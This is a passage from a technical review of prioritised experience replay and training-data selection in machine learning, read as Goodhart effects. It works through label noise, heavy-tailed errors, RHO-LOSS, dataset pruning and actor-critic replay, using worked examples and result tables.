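Carrasco-Davis and colleagues base uncertainty-prioritised replay on how much a learner can expect to find out from one more observation. Suppose the learner's uncertainty about a mean has variance E and a single draw has noise variance A. A standard Bayesian update on one draw reduces the learner's variance from E to EA / (E + A). The entropy of a normal distribution, a measure of uncertainty, is half the logarithm of its variance plus a constant. It therefore falls by

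½ log(1 + E / A)

and this quantity, the information gain, becomes the priority. In the earlier game with two distributions, where E was 1 for both and A was 1 for one and 4 for the other, the gains are 0.35 and 0.11. The quieter distribution now comes first, as it should.

A real agent has to estimate both variances. The Atari agent has ten output heads on a shared network, and each head predicts a whole distribution of future reward instead of a single average. Each transition trains only about half of the heads, chosen at random, so that they do not all learn the same thing. The agent estimates A by averaging the ten distributions and taking the variance of the result. It estimates E by adding the disagreement between the heads to the squared distance between their overall average and the target. Carrasco-Davis and colleagues include the distance because the heads can agree and all be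 wrong.

But the agent measures that distance to the one target it has stored, which includes the luck. For a coin flip that every head has learned perfectly, the squared distance is still 1 and A is 1, so the priority is ½ log 2, or about 0.35, instead of zero. The correction comes entirely from dividing by A, and its success depends on how well the heads estimate A for other transitions. A transition with no randomness and a learnable error of 0.5 has an E of 0.25 if the heads agree. Its priority is 1.63 if they estimate A as 0.01, which rightly places it above the coin flip, but only 0.20 if they estimate A as 0.5, which places it below. Once the error has shrunk to 0.005, the coin flip ranks higher again even with A at 0.01, unless the estimate of A has shrunk as well.

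In the slot-machine task, this priority produced estimates about as accurate as those from prioritising by the true distance to the mean. In the noisy maze, an agent using it learned faster than one using PER. On the full set of 57 Atari games, with three runs each, its median score stayed above those of PER and three other baselines throughout training.

The most informative comparison kept the ten-headed network and changed only the priority. Information gain did better than the TD-error, uniform sampling and E without the division. However, Carrasco-Davis and colleagues had tuned the step size and the priority exponent for their own method, and they ran the alternatives with the same settings. The extra heads raised training time from about 150 hours to 162.

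### Discounting unreliable targets

A large TD-error may also mean only that the agent's estimate for the next state is bad. Pleiss, Sutter and Schiffer (2025), in *Reliability-Adjusted Prioritized Experience Replay*, observe that the problem is worst early in an episode. The target for the last transition is simply the reward, and each earlier one relies on a longer chain of guesses. Their method, ReaPER, gives transition t a reliability of

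Rₜ = 1 − (sum of |δ| over the transitions after t) / (sum of |δ| over the whole episode)

and uses Rₜ^ω · |δₜ|^α as its priority. In an episode of four transitions that all have a TD-error of 0.5, the reliabilities are 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. The agent thus tends to learn an episode from back to front, and by the time it replays the early transitions, the estimates they depend on have improved.

Each change to a TD-error also changes the reliabilities of other transitions in the same episode, which the agent must then recompute. In a naive implementation, this work grows with the size of the buffer, but a more careful one limits it to part of one episode. ReaPER also needs tasks that end, because the calculation depends on each episode having a last transition.

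ReaPER does not correct for random rewards and can replay them even more than PER does. Suppose a four-step episode ends with the coin flip, which has a TD-error of 1, and the three earlier transitions each have a learnable error of 0.2. With all exponents at 1, PER gives the coin flip 63 per cent of the replay for this episode. ReaPER gives it 87 per cent, because it always counts the last transition as fully reliable and treats the earlier ones as less reliable when a large error follows them, even an unlearnable one. With the smaller published exponents (α = 0.6 for PER; α = 0.4 and ω = 0.2 for ReaPER), the shares are about equal, at 47 per cent for PER and 46 per cent for ReaPER.

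Pleiss and colleagues prove that ReaPER reduces the error in the agent's estimates at least as fast as PER, and PER at least as fast as uniform replay. The proof assumes that the error in a target is no larger than the sum of the later TD-errors. This assumption held in every test they ran on chains of four to ten steps, the same kind of chain that Schaul and colleagues used to motivate PER. But the proof also assumes that large TD-errors go with large true errors, and these chains have no random rewards, which could break that link.

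ReaPER's measured gains over PER are substantial. Over 20 runs, it needed 33 per cent fewer steps to reach a set score on CartPole (balancing a pole on a cart), 17 per cent fewer on Acrobot (swinging up a two-jointed arm) and 21 per cent fewer on LunarLander. On Atari-10, a ten-game subset whose scores closely predict the median over the full set, it beat PER on eight games and tied on two, with a median gain of 23 per cent in peak score. When the agent saw single frames, which hide the direction of movement, the median gain rose to 35 per cent. The exponents came from a trial of three combinations on one game, so heavy tuning can't explain these results.

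### Two tests of whether noise is the problem

Panahi and colleagues investigated when prioritising helps at all, and they tested their own correction as critically as the original. In one experiment, an agent starts at the left end of a corridor of 50 states and moves left or right at random, with a reward only at the right end. It uses a small neural network to learn the value of each state under this random policy. The researchers added skewed noise with a mean of zero to the reward, tuned every method separately and ran 30 trials.

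Panahi and colleagues compared expected PER with two other prioritised methods. Naive PER samples in direct proportion to |δ|, without importance weights or a softening exponent. Full PER has both and draws one transition in a thousand uniformly. Noise clearly hurt naive PER. Full PER held up well, and expected PER came between the two. They attribute full PER's robustness to its importance weights and uniform draws, although so few uniform draws can hardly have contributed much.

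Even without the noise, prioritising had only a limited advantage in the corridor. When the agent kept a separate table entry for each state, all three prioritised methods learned the values faster than uniform replay. With a neural network, the gap narrowed. When the agent also had to choose its moves, uniform replay beat naive and expected PER in the tabular version and tied with full PER. With neural networks, the methods performed too similarly to rank, even after 50 runs.

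The other experiment covers four small control tasks: CartPole, Acrobot, MountainCar (driving an underpowered car out of a valley) and Cliffworld (crossing a grid beside a cliff, with a large penalty for falling). For each method, Panahi and colleagues chose the learning rate that did best over 30 runs, then used it in 100 new runs. The new runs matter because the winning learning rate's original score is partly due to luck, which is a regressional Goodhart effect. No prioritised method learned faster than uniform replay on any task.

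The results on Cliffworld look slightly different in individual runs than in the averages. Agents with uniform replay sometimes collapsed late in training. Agents with naive or full PER also did, but less often. Agents with expected PER were noticeably steadier.

Panahi and colleagues infer from expected PER's failure to beat uniform replay that noise does not explain uniform sampling's advantage over PER. The inference seems sound for these four tasks, but all four have fixed rewards and deterministic physics in their standard form, so expected PER had little noise to average away. Its failure is evidence that something besides noise can hold PER back, and Panahi and colleagues trace one such problem to the way prioritised updates spread through a neural network and inflate its value estimates. The failure is weak evidence about very noisy tasks, and naive PER did suffer on the noisy corridor.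 Expected PER also removes noise imperfectly when there are actions to choose between, for the reason given above.

Out-of-date priorities do not seem to be the explanation either. In the corridor, recomputing every stored TD-error as often as every ten steps helped naive PER slightly in the tabular version but made no useful difference with neural networks.

### How PER has fared against uniform replay

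PER's record on Atari looks much better. In 2015, Schaul and colleagues reported that adding it to DQN improved the score on 41 of 49 games. Ten of the twelve leading Atari agents that Pleiss and colleagues list from the following years use PER. The other two are an agent with no replay and Dreamer-v3, whose developers found that prioritising improved it but left it out for simplicity.

Popularity is weaker evidence than controlled comparisons, and those disagree. Panahi and colleagues cite six follow-up studies and describe them as mixed. In ablations of Rainbow, which remove one component at a time, PER appeared useless or harmful on some games. Carrasco-Davis and colleagues picked five of these games for an extra test with a different learning algorithm. Over two runs per game, their priority clearly beat PER on four and matched it on the fifth.

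The table collects results for ordinary PER against uniform replay.

| Study | Tasks | PER compared with uniform replay | Runs per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schaul and colleagues | 57 Atari games | Median score 128 against 111 | 1 |
| Sujit and colleagues | 9 DeepMind Control tasks | Lower on 6 | 5 |
| Sujit and colleagues | 3 OpenAI Gym tasks | Lower on 3 | 5 |
| Sujit and colleagues | 5 simplified Atari games | Lower on 4 | 5 |
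| Panahi and colleagues | 4 small control tasks | No clear gain on any | 100 |
| Pleiss and colleagues | CartPole, Acrobot, LunarLander | 13, 10 and 20 per cent fewer steps to a set score | 20 |

The percentages in the last row follow from ReaPER's published gains over each method. Several of the differences that Sujit and colleagues report are much smaller than the spread between runs, but two are not. On Walker2d, a Gym task in which a two-legged robot learns to walk, PER scored 735 and uniform replay scored 2,854. On the simplified version of the game Seaquest, PER scored 6 and uniform replay scored 16.

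Pleiss and colleagues also ran uniform replay on Atari-10. ReaPER's median gain in peak score over uniform replay was 230 per cent, ten times its gain over PER, so PER must have been well ahead of uniform replay on many of these games. The gap is much larger than in 2015. This may be partly because the two studies summarise scores differently, but the baseline may also have been unusually weak.

### What could explain the disagreement

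Two studies tested PER on both CartPole and Acrobot and reached different conclusions. Both used networks with two layers of 64 units, so network size doesn't explain the difference, but the learning rates might. Panahi and colleagues tuned the rate for each method, while Pleiss and colleagues used one recommended rate per task for all methods. PER's importance weights can only shrink an update, so at the same nominal rate a PER agent tends to take smaller steps for a given error. If the recommended rate was a little too high for uniform replay, PER would gain an advantage unrelated to which transitions it selects. Neither study tested this directly.

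They also measured success differently. Pleiss and colleagues stopped each run when the agent first reached the set score, so an agent that would have collapsed later still counts as a success. Panahi and colleagues tracked performance throughout training. They also used a smaller buffer, with 10,000 transitions against Pleiss and colleagues' 100,000 for CartPole and 50,000 for Acrobot, so a priority score had fewer transitions to choose from.

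On Atari, too, the agents being compared differed in step size as well as in what they replayed. Schaul and colleagues cut the step size to a quarter when they added PER, and Pleiss and colleagues gave uniform replay the larger value that earlier papers recommend for it. Schaul and colleagues also chose PER's exponents by a search on eight of the games. It is therefore hard to tell how much of the Atari gains comes from selection alone, though none of this means that the gains are spurious.

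The type of task probably matters too. Most of PER's losses in the table come from robot tasks, where Sujit and colleagues used a different learning algorithm, Soft Actor-Critic, which trains a separate network to choose actions. They looked for the cause in Walker2d, where an episode ends when the robot falls. The robot can fall in many ways, so the value of a fall is hard to predict. PER's estimates for fallen states ranged from −115 to 793, compared with −88 to 258 for uniform replay. When Sujit and colleagues let episodes continue after a fall and changed nothing else, PER's average score rose from about 700 to 1,944.

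This is some of the best evidence that unpredictable outcomes can make PER fail outside toy problems, and it limits how far Panahi and colleagues' inference extends. But it comes from a single task, and letting the robot continue after a fall changes more than the noise. On Atari, by contrast, outcomes are nearly deterministic and rewards are often rare, so a large TD-error is more likely to indicate something worth learning. The Atari networks are also far larger than those in the small control tasks, but no study here varied network size on a fixed task, so the effect of size is unknown.

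### The corrected score is another proxy

None of the four corrections lets an agent observe learning value. Each replaces |δ| with an estimate that has its own errors, and selecting by that estimate also selects for those errors. The regressional effect therefore remains, with a smaller noise term if the correction works. "Regressional" is Manheim and Garrabrant's term, and none of the four papers uses it.

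Expected PER can leave much of the noise in the score. For the coin flip, h(s) should be 0, but every new outcome pulls it towards +1 or −1. With a step size of 0.1, its average distance from zero is about 0.18. In the illustrative buffer of 10,000 transitions, where all the learnable errors had shrunk to 0.005, the 100 coin flips took 67 per cent of the replay under PER with α = 1. With a priority of 0.18 each, they would take about 27 per cent, compared with 1 per cent under uniform sampling. A step size of 0.01 would cut this to about 10 per cent, but h(s) would then take roughly a hundred observations, instead of ten, to reflect a change in the agent's errors.

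The effect of an estimation error depends on whether all samples share it. Carrasco-Davis and colleagues point out that if every estimate of reducible uncertainty is too high by the same amount, sampling becomes more uniform. Two samples with true values of 0.9 and 0.1 should get 90 and 10 per cent of the draws, but if the agent overestimates both by 1, they get 63 and 37 per cent. A shared error like this removes much of the benefit of the correction but does little other harm.

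Errors that differ between samples are more dangerous because they change the ranking. Carrasco-Davis and colleagues note that their kind of output head tends to underestimate variance because it misses rare outcomes. Suppose an action gives a reward of 10 one time in a hundred and 0 otherwise, and the agent has learned its average value of 0.1. The true variance is 0.99, which would give a stored transition with the reward of 10 a priority of about 2.3. If the heads have missed these rewards and estimate the variance at 0.01, the same transition gets a priority of about 4.6, and the agent replays a purely lucky outcome about twice as often as it would with the right variance.

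A corrected score can also appear robust only because its errors have made the sampling almost uniform. Panahi and colleagues suspect something similar of full PER, which matched uniform replay in the tabular corridor and sampled more uniformly than the other prioritised methods. To rule this out, a study has to compare the corrected score with uniform sampling on an otherwise identical agent. Carrasco-Davis and colleagues did so on Atari, and their score performed better than uniform sampling.

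## Do extreme scores mean something different from moderate ones?

Noise makes high priority scores overstate a sample's value, but in the simplest model, high-scoring samples are still worth more on average than moderate-scoring ones. If the highest-scoring samples are worth less than those in the middle, selecting more strictly eventually harms training. This reversal distinguishes the extremal effect from the regressional one.

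### A test for reversal

One can look for a reversal by training on smaller and smaller top-scoring shares of the data. Each share needs to be compared with a random sample of the same size, because training on less data usually lowers accuracy no matter how the data is selected.

With independent normal noise there is no reversal, because the expected learning value rises in proportion to the score. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, show that much the same holds when value and noise are correlated but jointly normal. Above a high threshold m, the expected value approaches

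(a + c) / (a + b + 2c) · m

where a is the variance of the value, b the variance of the noise and c their covariance. They assume that a is larger than b, which makes the factor positive. Without that assumption it can be negative. With a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, for example, it is −0.25. But the score is then misleading over its whole range, and a simple check of the overall correlation would reveal this. Jointly normal errors cannot make the value rise with the score and then fall.

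A fall at the top therefore means that either very large errors are much more common than under a normal distribution, or the highest scores belong to a different kind of sample.

### How heavy tails produce a reversal

The tail of a distribution describes how quickly large values become rare. To see why it matters, suppose that half of all samples have a learning value of 1 and half have a value of 0, and that the score adds independent noise with probability density p. A sample that scores m has either a value of 1 and noise of m − 1, or a value of 0 and noise of m. The odds that it is one of the good samples are

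p(m − 1) / p(m)

Good samples need less noise than bad ones to reach the same score. How much this helps them depends on how fast p falls. The table gives the percentage of good samples at each score for normal noise with variance 1, exponential noise with mean 1, and power-law noise with a density proportional to x^−3.5 from x = 1 upwards.

| Noise | Score 2 | Score 5 | Score 10 | Score 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
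| Normal | 82 | 99 | 100 | 100 |
| Exponential | 73 | 73 | 73 | 73 |
| Power law | 92 | 69 | 59 | 51 |

Under normal noise, a very high score is almost proof that a sample is good. Under exponential noise, a score of 100 is no stronger evidence of a good sample than a score of 2. Under power-law noise, an error of 100 is nearly as common as an error of 99, so the highest scores provide almost no information about whether a sample is good.

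El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove a similar pattern for a goal spread evenly between 0 and 1. With exponential noise, the average goal among the selected options rises and then levels off as selection gets stricter, which they call a weak Goodhart's law. With power-law noise, it rises and then falls back to the average of all options. Score and goal become negatively correlated among the top options, and they call this a strong Goodhart's law.

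The negative correlation arises because the larger the power-law error a sample needs to pass the threshold, the further it overshoots on average. If the density is proportional to x^−β, an error that exceeds x does so by x / (β − 2) on average. With β = 3.5, the average overshoot is 6 for a sample that needs an error of 9 and 6.7 for one that needs an error of 10. Low-value samples need larger errors, so those that pass tend to get the highest scores.

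This can happen even when the score and the goal are almost perfectly correlated. In El-Mhamdi and Hoang's plotted example, the standard deviation of the noise is 1/256 of the goal's, which implies an overall correlation above 0.99999, yet the average goal still falls back under strong enough selection. Their rough guide is that selecting a share smaller than √(1/ρ² − 1) can be counterproductive, where ρ is the correlation between score and goal. At a correlation of 0.9, that share is about half of the options. Avoiding this risk while keeping only the top tenth would require a correlation of about 0.995, far higher than anyone has claimed for a priority score.

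### Errors that depend on the value

If the noise is independent of the value, samples selected by a score threshold can't be worse on average than random ones, however heavy the noise's tail. This is because a better sample always has at least as good a chance of passing the threshold as a worse one. If selection does worse than chance, the errors must depend on the value, or the samples must affect one another's value.

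El-Mhamdi and Hoang also construct a case in which the error depends on the goal. The error has a mean of zero and the same variance at every level of the goal, but its tail is heavier for worse options. As the score threshold rises, the expected goal value of the options above it falls without limit.

Majka and El-Mhamdi study a milder example, in which the goal cannot fall below zero and large errors tend to occur with small values of the goal. As the threshold m rises, the expected goal shrinks towards zero roughly as 1 / m^(b−1), where a larger b means a lighter tail. A lighter tail therefore makes the expected goal fall faster, the opposite of the usual pattern when errors are independent of the goal. One can't predict the harm from the heaviness of the tail without also knowing how the errors relate to the goal.

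Such errors need not involve chance. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated a recommendation algorithm whose designers misjudge how strongly past content changes a user's preferences. Across 100,000 settings of the algorithm, measured and true satisfaction had a correlation of 0.8. But the setting with the highest measured satisfaction scored only 986 on true satisfaction, compared with about 56,500 for the best setting. El-Mhamdi and Hoang present this as a suggestive toy example, not as evidence about real systems.

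### A tenth of the labels are wrong

Wrong labels plausibly cause value-dependent errors in training data. A photograph of a cat labelled "dog" produces a large loss in a good classifier, and training on it makes the classifier worse.

Suppose 90 per cent of the examples in a dataset have correct labels. These examples have losses spread evenly from 0 to 2, and the learning value of each equals its loss. The other 10 per cent have wrong labels, losses above 2 and a learning value of −1. The average learning value of the dataset is 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.8.

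Keeping the half with the highest loss selects all the mislabelled examples, but also the most valuable correct ones. The correct examples in this half have losses between 1.11 and 2, averaging 1.56. They make up four-fifths of the selection, so selecting by loss raises the average value to 0.8 × 1.56 − 0.2 × 1 = 1.04.

| Share kept, by highest loss | Average learning value |
|---|---|
| All | 0.80 |
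| Top half | 1.04 |
| Top fifth | 0.44 |
| Top tenth | −1.00 |

The best share to keep is about 53 per cent. When less than 28 per cent is kept, selection by loss does worse than random selection, and the top tenth consists entirely of mislabelled examples. A trial that kept half of the data would show that the score works, but not that it fails when only a tenth is kept.

### Training on the highest losses

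Mindermann, Razzak and colleagues (2021) ran an experiment close to this example in *Prioritized training on points that are learnable, worth learning*. They gave random labels to 10 per cent of the images in three datasets. At each step they drew a large batch, ranked the images by the network's current loss and trained only on those with the highest loss. The selected images were "overwhelmingly" the mislabelled ones, and accuracy on test images fell well below that of random selection.

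They also tried the opposite rule, which avoids images that a separately trained model predicts poorly. The rule removed most of the wrong labels but did no better than random selection, because it also favoured easy images that the network had already learned.

In a larger study a year later, *Prioritized Training on Points that are Learnable, Worth Learning*, Mindermann, Brauner and colleagues (2022) kept the top tenth of each large batch. In their noisy datasets, a tenth of the labels were also wrong. The table shows final test accuracy in per cent, with their own method, RHO-LOSS, in the last column.

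| Dataset | Highest loss | Gradient length, with importance weights | Uniform | RHO-LOSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 90 | 89 | 87 | 91 |
| CIFAR-10, 10% wrong labels | 28 | 84 | 85 | 91 |
| CIFAR-100 | 42 | 55 | 54 | 61 |
| CIFAR-100, 10% wrong labels | 4 | 48 | 50 | 60 |
| CINIC-10 | 36 | 82 | 80 | 83 |
| CINIC-10, 10% wrong labels | 16 | 79 | 78 | 82 |
| Clothing-1M | 65 | 70 | 70 | 72 |

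CIFAR-100 has a hundred classes of small photographs, CINIC-10 is a larger dataset related to CIFAR-10, and Clothing-1M contains a million clothing photographs from the web, many mislabelled.

On CIFAR-10, the wrong labels reduced accuracy by 2 percentage points under uniform sampling and by 62 under high-loss selection. Uniform sampling draws about nine correctly labelled images for each mislabelled one, and their updates largely outweigh its effect. High-loss selection picks the mislabelled images and skips most of the correctly labelled ones. With the coin-flip rewards discussed earlier, selecting noise mostly wasted updates because those from wins and losses could cancel, but here it systematically pushes the network in the wrong direction.

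Importance weights limit the damage. Selecting images by gradient length gave 23 per cent on the noisy CIFAR-10 without weights and 84 per cent with them. The weights keep the average update close to that of uniform sampling. They also limit the gains, since the weighted method was never more than 2 points better than uniform sampling on any dataset in the table.

Wrong labels can't be the whole explanation, because high-loss selection also did much worse than uniform sampling on CIFAR-100 and CINIC-10 with no added noise. Selecting rare kinds of image may be part of the reason. Mindermann and colleagues built a version of CIFAR-100 in which 80 per cent of the images came from 20 of the classes, and high-loss selection chose images from the rare classes more often than uniform sampling did. These images had correct labels that the network could learn, but the classes were also rare in the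 test set, so learning them improved test accuracy very little.

Prioritising rare classes helped in Schaul and colleagues' handwritten-digit test, where the digits that were rare in training were as common as the others in the test set. The same high loss can therefore indicate a valuable example or a nearly useless one, depending on the evaluation data.

### Subtracting the loss that training cannot remove

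RHO-LOSS (reducible holdout loss) is the method for labelled data that Sujit and colleagues later adapted for replay. Ideally, it would train on the example that most improves the model's predictions on a holdout set, which is data kept out of training. Testing each candidate directly would require a training step and a pass through the holdout set.

Bayes' rule offers a shortcut. The amount by which learning one example would raise the log-probability of the holdout labels equals the amount by which learning the holdout labels would raise the log-probability of that example's label. The second quantity is a difference between two losses on the same example, and with some approximation it becomes

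score = L(y | x; D) − L(y | x; H)

Here x is the input, y is its label, D is the data the current model has trained on so far, and H is the holdout set. The first term is the current model's loss. The second is the loss of a separate, often much smaller model trained only on H, and it estimates the irreducible error.

Three invented examples show the effect. Each loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the label.

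| Example | Current model | Holdout model | Loss | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong label | 1% | 2% | 4.61 | 0.69 |
| Correct, not yet learned | 10% | 80% | 2.30 | 2.08 |
| Correct, already learned | 98% | 80% | 0.02 | −0.20 |

Ranking by the difference puts the useful example first, ahead of the mislabelled one that ranks first by loss. It also lowers the rank of rare kinds of input, because the holdout set contains few similar cases and the holdout model predicts them badly.

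The score relies on considerable approximations. Mindermann and colleagues compared the approximate score with a far more faithful version, which retrained five networks after every step. On noisy handwritten digits, the two rankings had a correlation of only 0.51. The method still worked well in their experiments. On Clothing-1M with one standard network, it needed 2 passes through the data to match the best accuracy that uniform sampling reached in 50, even though the holdout model was only 62 per cent accurate.

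A later test was less favourable to RHO-LOSS. Kaddour, Key and colleagues (2023), in *No Train No Gain*, trained BERT, a language model that learns to fill in missing words, for fixed amounts of computing time. After 24 hours, the model trained with RHO-LOSS had a validation loss of 2.16, against 2.10 for ordinary training. On GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, the RHO-LOSS model scored 77.8 and the ordinary one 78.3.

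Much of the compute went to scoring text that the model then did not train on. Kaddour and colleagues therefore repeated a 12-hour comparison without counting the compute used for selection. RHO-LOSS reached a slightly better validation loss than random selection (2.19 against 2.21) but a lower GLUE score (77.2 against 77.8). This suggests that its selections were not much more useful than random ones in this setting.

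The two studies do not directly contradict each other, because their conditions differed. Mindermann and colleagues measured training in passes through the data and assumed that extra machines could do the scoring, and their largest gains came on data with many wrong labels. Kaddour and colleagues added no noise. Their model also scored whole sequences of 128 tokens (words or pieces of words), which may average out much of the unpredictability of single words.

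Kaddour and colleagues also tested a gentler form of high-loss selection, in which sequences with higher loss rankings are more likely to be accepted. In the 12-hour test that did not count selection time, a top-ranked sequence was about twice as likely to enter training as a middle-ranked one. The method had little effect on performance, with a GLUE score of 77.9. High-loss selection can therefore avoid the collapse seen on noisy images, but this test used both cleaner data and weaker selection, so it is unclear whether either change alone would be enough.

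### Pruning a dataset by its errors

A pruning method scores the examples once, permanently discards some of them and trains a new network on the rest. Paul and colleagues pruned CIFAR-10 using the EL2N (error L2-norm) score, which is the distance between prediction and label, averaged over several networks. An example scores 0.95 if a network spreads its prediction evenly over the ten classes, and √2 (about 1.41), the maximum, if the network is certain of a wrong class.

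Independent heavy-tailed noise cannot explain a drop in example quality at the top of the EL2N scale, because errors of unlimited size would push some scores past this ceiling. If the highest-scoring examples are worse than moderate ones, the cause must be the kind of examples they are or the combined effect of the selected examples.

Paul and colleagues looked for such a fall with a sliding window. They sorted CIFAR-10 by EL2N score, trained on a block containing 40 per cent of the images and repeated this with blocks further up the scale. Accuracy rose as the block moved up, until the block included the very highest scores. Even with the dataset's original labels, the best block left out the 500 or so highest-scoring images out of 50,000. When they replaced 10 per cent of the labels with random ones, the best block left out more of the top images.

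The images with the very highest scores tended to be atypical of their class, have unusual backgrounds or angles, or have doubtful labels. The effect was smaller when Paul and colleagues discarded less of the data, as expected if a small group of bad examples matters more in a smaller selection.

In *Lightweight Dataset Pruning without Full Training via Example Difficulty and Prediction Uncertainty*, Cho, Kang and colleagues (2025) report results over a wider range of selection strengths, with no added label noise. The table shows test accuracy in per cent when they kept the examples with the highest EL2N scores or a random sample of the same size.

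| Share discarded | CIFAR-10, EL2N | CIFAR-10, random | CIFAR-100, EL2N | CIFAR-100, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 95.4 | 94.4 | 77.1 | 75.2 |
| 50% | 95.2 | 93.2 | 69.0 | 71.7 |
| 70% | 91.6 | 90.5 | 34.6 | 64.9 |
| 80% | 74.7 | 88.3 | 19.5 | 59.2 |
| 90% | 38.7 | 83.7 | 8.9 | 45.1 |

On both datasets, the score helps under mild selection but does far worse than chance under strict selection, so it fails the test. The reversal comes much earlier on CIFAR-100, which has a tenth as many images per class.

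Paul and colleagues suggest that a small set of very difficult examples covers the data poorly and may leave out whole groups of ordinary images. The top-scoring images need not be bad in themselves, because an image's learning value can depend on which other images remain. For example, an odd photograph of a horse may be useful only to a network that has also been trained on many normal ones.

Two results support this explanation. Cho and colleagues' own score, DUAL, combines how hard an example is with how much the network's prediction for it fluctuates. When they discarded 90 per cent of CIFAR-10 and kept the examples with the highest DUAL scores, accuracy was 55 per cent. When they used the same score but sampled in a way that let in more easy examples, accuracy rose to 87 per cent, slightly above random selection.

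Freese and Theunissen (2026) report the other result in *Data Pruning*. They reversed the usual rankings from EL2N and the forgetting score, which counts how often a network gets an example right and later gets it wrong. When they discarded nearly all of a clean dataset, keeping the examples ranked least important worked better than keeping those ranked most important. Random selection beat both, which suggests that a very small training set needs a mixture of easy and hard examples.

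Label noise made the failure much worse. Freese and Theunissen corrupted 30 per cent of the labels in three datasets: artificial data, handwritten digits and CIFAR-10. When they discarded low-scoring examples first, as is usual, accuracy collapsed, because the corrupted examples mostly had the highest scores and so were removed last. When they discarded high-scoring examples first, accuracy initially improved. On the digits and CIFAR-10, the reversed EL2N ranking did nearly as well as an oracle that removed the mislabelled examples first.

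In the earlier illustration, reversing the ranking helps at first because the highest-loss 10 per cent of examples are mislabelled, and discarding them raises the average value from 0.8 to 1.0. After that, the reversed ranking discards the most useful correct examples, and once it has removed more than 28 per cent of the data, the average is below its original 0.8.

Freese and Theunissen warn that the method may look better with artificial noise than it would with real mistakes. Random relabelling often produces absurd labels that are easy to detect, whereas human errors tend to involve ambiguous images. They also tested only small classification datasets, so it is unclear how far the result extends to larger ones.

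### Training the actor on the critic's worst estimates

In reinforcement learning, the same high score can mean different things for different parts of an agent. A robot that can turn a joint by any amount has infinitely many possible actions, so it can't compare the value of each one as DQN does. An actor-critic agent therefore uses one network, the critic, to learn the values Q(s, a) and another, the actor, to choose actions. Training changes the actor so that it chooses actions the critic scores higher.

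PER usually trains the actor and the critic on the same high-error transitions. Saglam, Mutlu and colleagues (2022) argue in *Actor Prioritized Experience Replay* that this suits the critic but not the actor. A large TD-error suggests that the critic's estimates are poor in that part of the task, so an actor that follows them may learn the wrong thing.

Suppose an action is a single number a, and its true value in some state is −(a − 1)², which is highest at a = 1. The critic wrongly estimates this value as −(a − 3)², which is highest at a = 3. If the actor currently chooses a = 2, increasing a raises the critic's estimate but lowers the true value, so an update that follows the critic makes the actor worse.

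To connect this problem with the TD-error, Saglam and colleagues split δ into two estimation errors:

δ = x + γ · y

The term x is the true value of the current action minus the critic's estimate, and y is the critic's estimate for the next action minus its true value. If δ is not zero, at least one of the estimates is wrong. Saglam and colleagues prove that for some transitions a larger TD-error goes with a larger estimation error, and argue that the actor's update can then diverge from the correct one.

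This result does not show that large TD-errors always mislead the actor. The argument assumes that correct estimates produce no TD-error, which is false when rewards are random, as in the earlier coin flip. A critic may also overrate every action in a state by the same amount. Its error is then large, but it still ranks the actions correctly, so the actor can learn from it.

Conversely, a small TD-error doesn't guarantee a good critic. If γ is 0.9 and the critic overrates the current action by 9 and the next by 10, then x is −9, γ · y is 9, and δ is zero. Low-error transitions may be safer for the actor on average, but that doesn't follow from the algebra alone.

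The remedy, LA3P, trains the critic mostly on transitions with large TD-errors and the actor mostly on those with small ones. Both networks also train on a shared set of uniformly sampled transitions. Saglam and colleagues consider this shared set essential because the critic has to evaluate the actions that the actor chooses.

They also change the critic's loss function because a few extreme errors can otherwise dominate training, which is a risk for other agents too. With a squared loss, the size of an update is proportional to |δ|. If the agent also draws transitions in proportion to |δ| and uses no importance weights, a transition's average effect is proportional to δ², so an error ten times as large has a hundred times the effect.

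Saglam and colleagues report that LA3P clearly outperformed PER and several corrected versions of it on every simulated robot task they tested, and that removing any one component of LA3P made it worse. This supports their view of the actor, although the gains come from several changes working together. Their view may also help explain why PER performed worse than uniform replay on most of the robot tasks in Sujit and colleagues' study, which also used an actor-critic agent.

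These results are consistent with the TD-error being a reasonable proxy for how much the critic can learn but a poor one for how much the actor can. On this reading, a single priority score represents two learning values that may move in opposite directions. The results do not show that value rises with the TD-error and then falls.

### Noise or a separate regime?

Wrong labels fit two categories in the Goodhart taxonomy. A labelling mistake is a chance event, and the extra loss it causes is irreducible error, like the luck in a coin-flip reward. On this view, high-loss selection has a severe regressional effect. But wrong labels also change how loss relates to value. In the illustration, value rises by one unit for each unit of loss up to a loss of 2, and is −1 at any higher loss. This matches Manheim and Garrabrant's change of regime, which is an extremal effect. The studies of loss, pruning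 and actor training do not use these terms, so both classifications are interpretations.

The choice suggests different remedies. Someone who treats the wrong labels as normally distributed noise would shrink every score by the same factor, which would leave the top tenth full of wrong labels, whereas someone who recognises them as a separate group would put a limit on the score.

The two remedies are less different than they seem. Let q be the probability that an example with loss m has a wrong label. With the values from the illustration, its expected learning value is

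(1 − q) · m − q

This is also a form of shrinkage, but it allows for two groups of examples. If q stays low for moderate losses and rises steeply for high ones, the expected value climbs and then drops, so a correct Bayesian estimate behaves like a cap. The break-even point is q = m / (1 + m). An example with a loss of 3 is therefore worth training on if the chance of a wrong label is below 75 per cent, but the threshold falls to 50 per cent for a loss of 1.

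A cap can either clip the score, so that everything above the limit has the same priority, or exclude everything above the limit. Suppose that every mislabelled example in the illustration has a loss of 4 and that training draws examples in proportion to their loss.

| Rule | Average learning value per draw |
|---|---|
| Uniform sampling | 0.80 |
| In proportion to loss | 0.62 |
| In proportion to loss, clipped at 2 | 0.91 |
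| In proportion to loss, excluding losses above 2 | 1.33 |

Clipping makes prioritising worthwhile again, but exclusion works much better because the mislabelled examples are harmful. Schaul and colleagues also clipped TD-errors on Atari. Clipping is better suited to errors that are uninformative than to errors that are misleading.

It is hard to know where to put the limit, but in the illustration it is much better to discard slightly too much than too little. Suppose one discards the examples with the highest losses and trains on the next tenth of the data. Discarding exactly the 10 per cent with wrong labels gives an average value of 1.89. Discarding 20 per cent still gives 1.67, but discarding only 5 per cent gives 0.47.

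Discarding the highest-scoring examples may be riskier with real data, because some of the hardest examples are correctly labelled and the only ones of their kind. Paul and colleagues cite theoretical work showing that memorising such examples can improve accuracy on new data. They recommend using a validation set to choose both ends of the window of scores to keep, and advise caution about discarding high scores without one.

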